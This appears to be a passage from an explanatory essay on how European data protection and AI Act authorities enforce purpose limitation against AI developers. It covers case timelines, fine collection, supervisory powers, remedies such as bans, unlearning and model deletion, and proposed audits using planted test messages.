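Smaller authorities have fewer results to report. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025, carried out 244 inspections and imposed two fines totaling 47,000 euros. Across the European Economic Area, 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to EDPB figures that PPC Land cites. Many of the other cases were minor or ended in a settlement, so the percentage doesn't measure how many serious breaches went unpunished.

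The time that cases take varies enormously.

| Case | Start | Latest result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's training on public posts (Cologne court) | Application, 12 May 2025 | Injunction refused, 23 May 2025 | 11 days |
| OpenAI (Garante, then Rome court) | Ban, 30 March 2023 | Fine, November 2024, annulled March 2026 | 19 months to the fine, almost 3 years to the annulment |
| Google's location data (DPC) | Inquiry opened, February 2020 | Fine, September 2026 | 6 years and 7 months |
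| Cyberattack on an Irish hospital laboratory (DPC) | Inquiry opened, October 2019 | Draft decision, December 2025 | Over 6 years, unfinished at the end of 2025 |
| A user's request for his or her data from Meta (DPC) | Request, 2018 | Preliminary draft, October 2025 | About 7 years, unfinished at the end of 2025 |

The lead-authority system accounts for some of the delay. The DPC has to send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and any of them can object. If they can't agree, the EDPB settles the dispute. The company can then go to court. Meta sued earlier, challenging the preliminary draft in the last row two months after receiving it. But the hospital case involved no other country and took as long as Google's, so a simpler procedure between authorities would not be enough to make the DPC fast.

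Collecting a fine takes longer still, because an Irish court has to confirm it first. In 2025 the DPC imposed 530.8 million euros in fines and collected 125,000 euros, all from a public education board in Dublin that had accepted the findings and apologised. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the totals since the GDPR began at about 4.5 billion euros imposed and barely 20 million paid, or less than half a percent.

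Most of the rest may still be paid. TikTok, for example, has appealed against its fine of 530 million euros, and a court ruling in June 2026 led the DPC to reconsider the accompanying ban on data transfers (*Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, The Irish Times, 2026). For AI, the delay itself is the problem, because developers replace their models every few months and a decision that takes six years will concern a model that nobody has used for a long time.

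### Who would police the intended purpose

The AI Act relies mainly on market surveillance authorities to check declared purposes. These national bodies also take unsafe toys and machines off the market. For high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and the courts, member states must appoint their data protection authority or a body with similar independence to do these checks.

These authorities will be able to demand a high-risk system's documentation and full access to its training, validation and test data. Under Article 80, they can also re-examine a system whose provider has claimed the exemption for minor tasks, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. For example, if the provider of a recruitment tool claimed that it only tidied up CVs, an authority could test whether it ranked people.

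Under Article 75, as amended by the AI Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most general-purpose AI systems built by the model's own developer. National authorities still supervise most products that one company builds on another company's model.

Article 75(2) covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the high-risk rules, it must work with the AI Office to evaluate the system and inform the other national authorities. If the authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office under Article 75(3) to obtain that information, and the office must pass it on within 30 days.

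The wording "can be used" refers to what the system is able to do, not what its provider intends. The office assistant therefore fits the description in Article 75(2) even though its provider has excluded every listed use. But if the exclusion holds, the authorities have no high-risk duties to enforce against the provider. Their best evidence that the exclusion is a pretence would be the provider's usage data, which might show thousands of customers ranking applicants every week. Authorities will probably begin with the advertisements, however, because usage data are not public.

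The supermarket chain that scores applicants with a writing assistant, and so takes on a provider's duties, would presumably answer to its national authority, because the chain didn't develop the model. But the authority would first have to find out that the chain is using the assistant this way. It's possible that nobody outside the personnel department knows, and rejected applicants learn only that they were rejected.

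It is too early to judge how well any of this works, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. The preparations have not been encouraging. Many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Ireland's DPC is preparing for its duties under the AI Act while handling a caseload that grew by almost half in a year. The Act requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, so there should eventually be official figures for the whole EU.

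### What each remedy does to a model in use

Suppose an authority establishes that a developer trained its model on data collected for another purpose. By then the model is running, and customers depend on it.

| Remedy | Effect on the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | None, unless the developer decides that the model isn't worth the risk | Google, 2026, for a service other than a model |
| Temporary ban on processing | People in that country lose the service, but the weights stay as they are | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
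| Deletion of the training data | The model keeps what it learned, but the developer can't use the data for the next one | X, 2024 |
| Removal of particular data from the model | The model should behave as if it had never seen them, which is hard to prove | None of the cases above |
| Deletion of the model | The developer has to start again, but copies held by others survive | Everalbum, 2021 |
| Withdrawal from the market under the AI Act | The product is no longer on sale in the EU, but the weights still work elsewhere | None yet for high-risk systems |
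| Commitment before training | The model never learns from the data | Private messages, 2026 |

The maximum fine for breaching purpose limitation is 20 million euros or 4 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine of that size may deter future breaches, but it doesn't help the people whose data the model has already learned from, and the developer keeps any advantage the data gave it.

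A ban has the most immediate effect. OpenAI accepted a list of demands within two weeks of the Italian ban, whereas the fine for the same conduct took 19 months and was later overturned. But banning a general-purpose model also stops all the uses that nobody objects to. A ban works best as a way to get a company to negotiate.

Machine unlearning means removing particular data from a trained model. The only certain method is to retrain the model without that data, which costs about as much as the original training. Cheaper methods adjust the weights until the model no longer reproduces the data, but a cleverly worded question may still retrieve it, and an authority can't easily verify that it is gone.

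Unlearning is also a poor remedy for a breach of purpose. If the hospital sold its voice model to an insurer, the complaint would be that the model can detect depression in callers. Removing one patient's recording would barely affect that ability. The authority could eliminate it only by making the insurer delete the model.

Deletion is proportionate for a narrow model like that one. But it is hard to imagine an authority ordering it for a leading general-purpose model that thousands of businesses have built into their products, when the unlawful data were a small part of the trillions of words used to train it. The EDPB accepts deletion in serious cases, but no European authority has ordered it for such a model.

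As an intermediate option, an authority could require the developer to leave the data out of the next version and withdraw the old version by a set date. Developers replace their models often, so this would cost them relatively little, and customers would have time to switch. But the authority would have to act within months, before the developer trains the next version on the same data.

### What would count as evidence

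The DPC's inquiry into Grok is the closest thing to a test of whether purpose limitation can be enforced against a general-purpose model. If the DPC finds that training on old posts was incompatible with the reason people wrote them, and the finding survives in court while X still runs a model trained on those posts, that would show that it can. If the DPC finds only that the privacy notice was unclear, the inquiry will have ended like the others. A finding that the training was compatible would also be useful, because other developers would learn where the limit is.

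That would still not show that authorities can detect a hidden breach, because X's use of posts was publicly known. A trial could test how well they detect one. A few companies would agree to let some of their teams use a general-purpose assistant outside its declared purpose, on invented data, without telling the inspectors which teams. One group of inspectors would see only the company's documents. A second would also see the usage logs, and a third could question the staff and test the system. If the first group found hardly any of the off-purpose uses and the second found most of them, authorities would know to demand logs instead of longer privacy notices.

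The DPC could check the promises of December 2026 sooner by planting messages of the kind described above. It could repeat an invented address across hundreds of test mailboxes, so that a model trained on them would be more likely to reproduce it, and publish the result for each company. A single positive result would prove that a company had broken its promise, though even a run of negative results would not prove that the companies had kept theirs.
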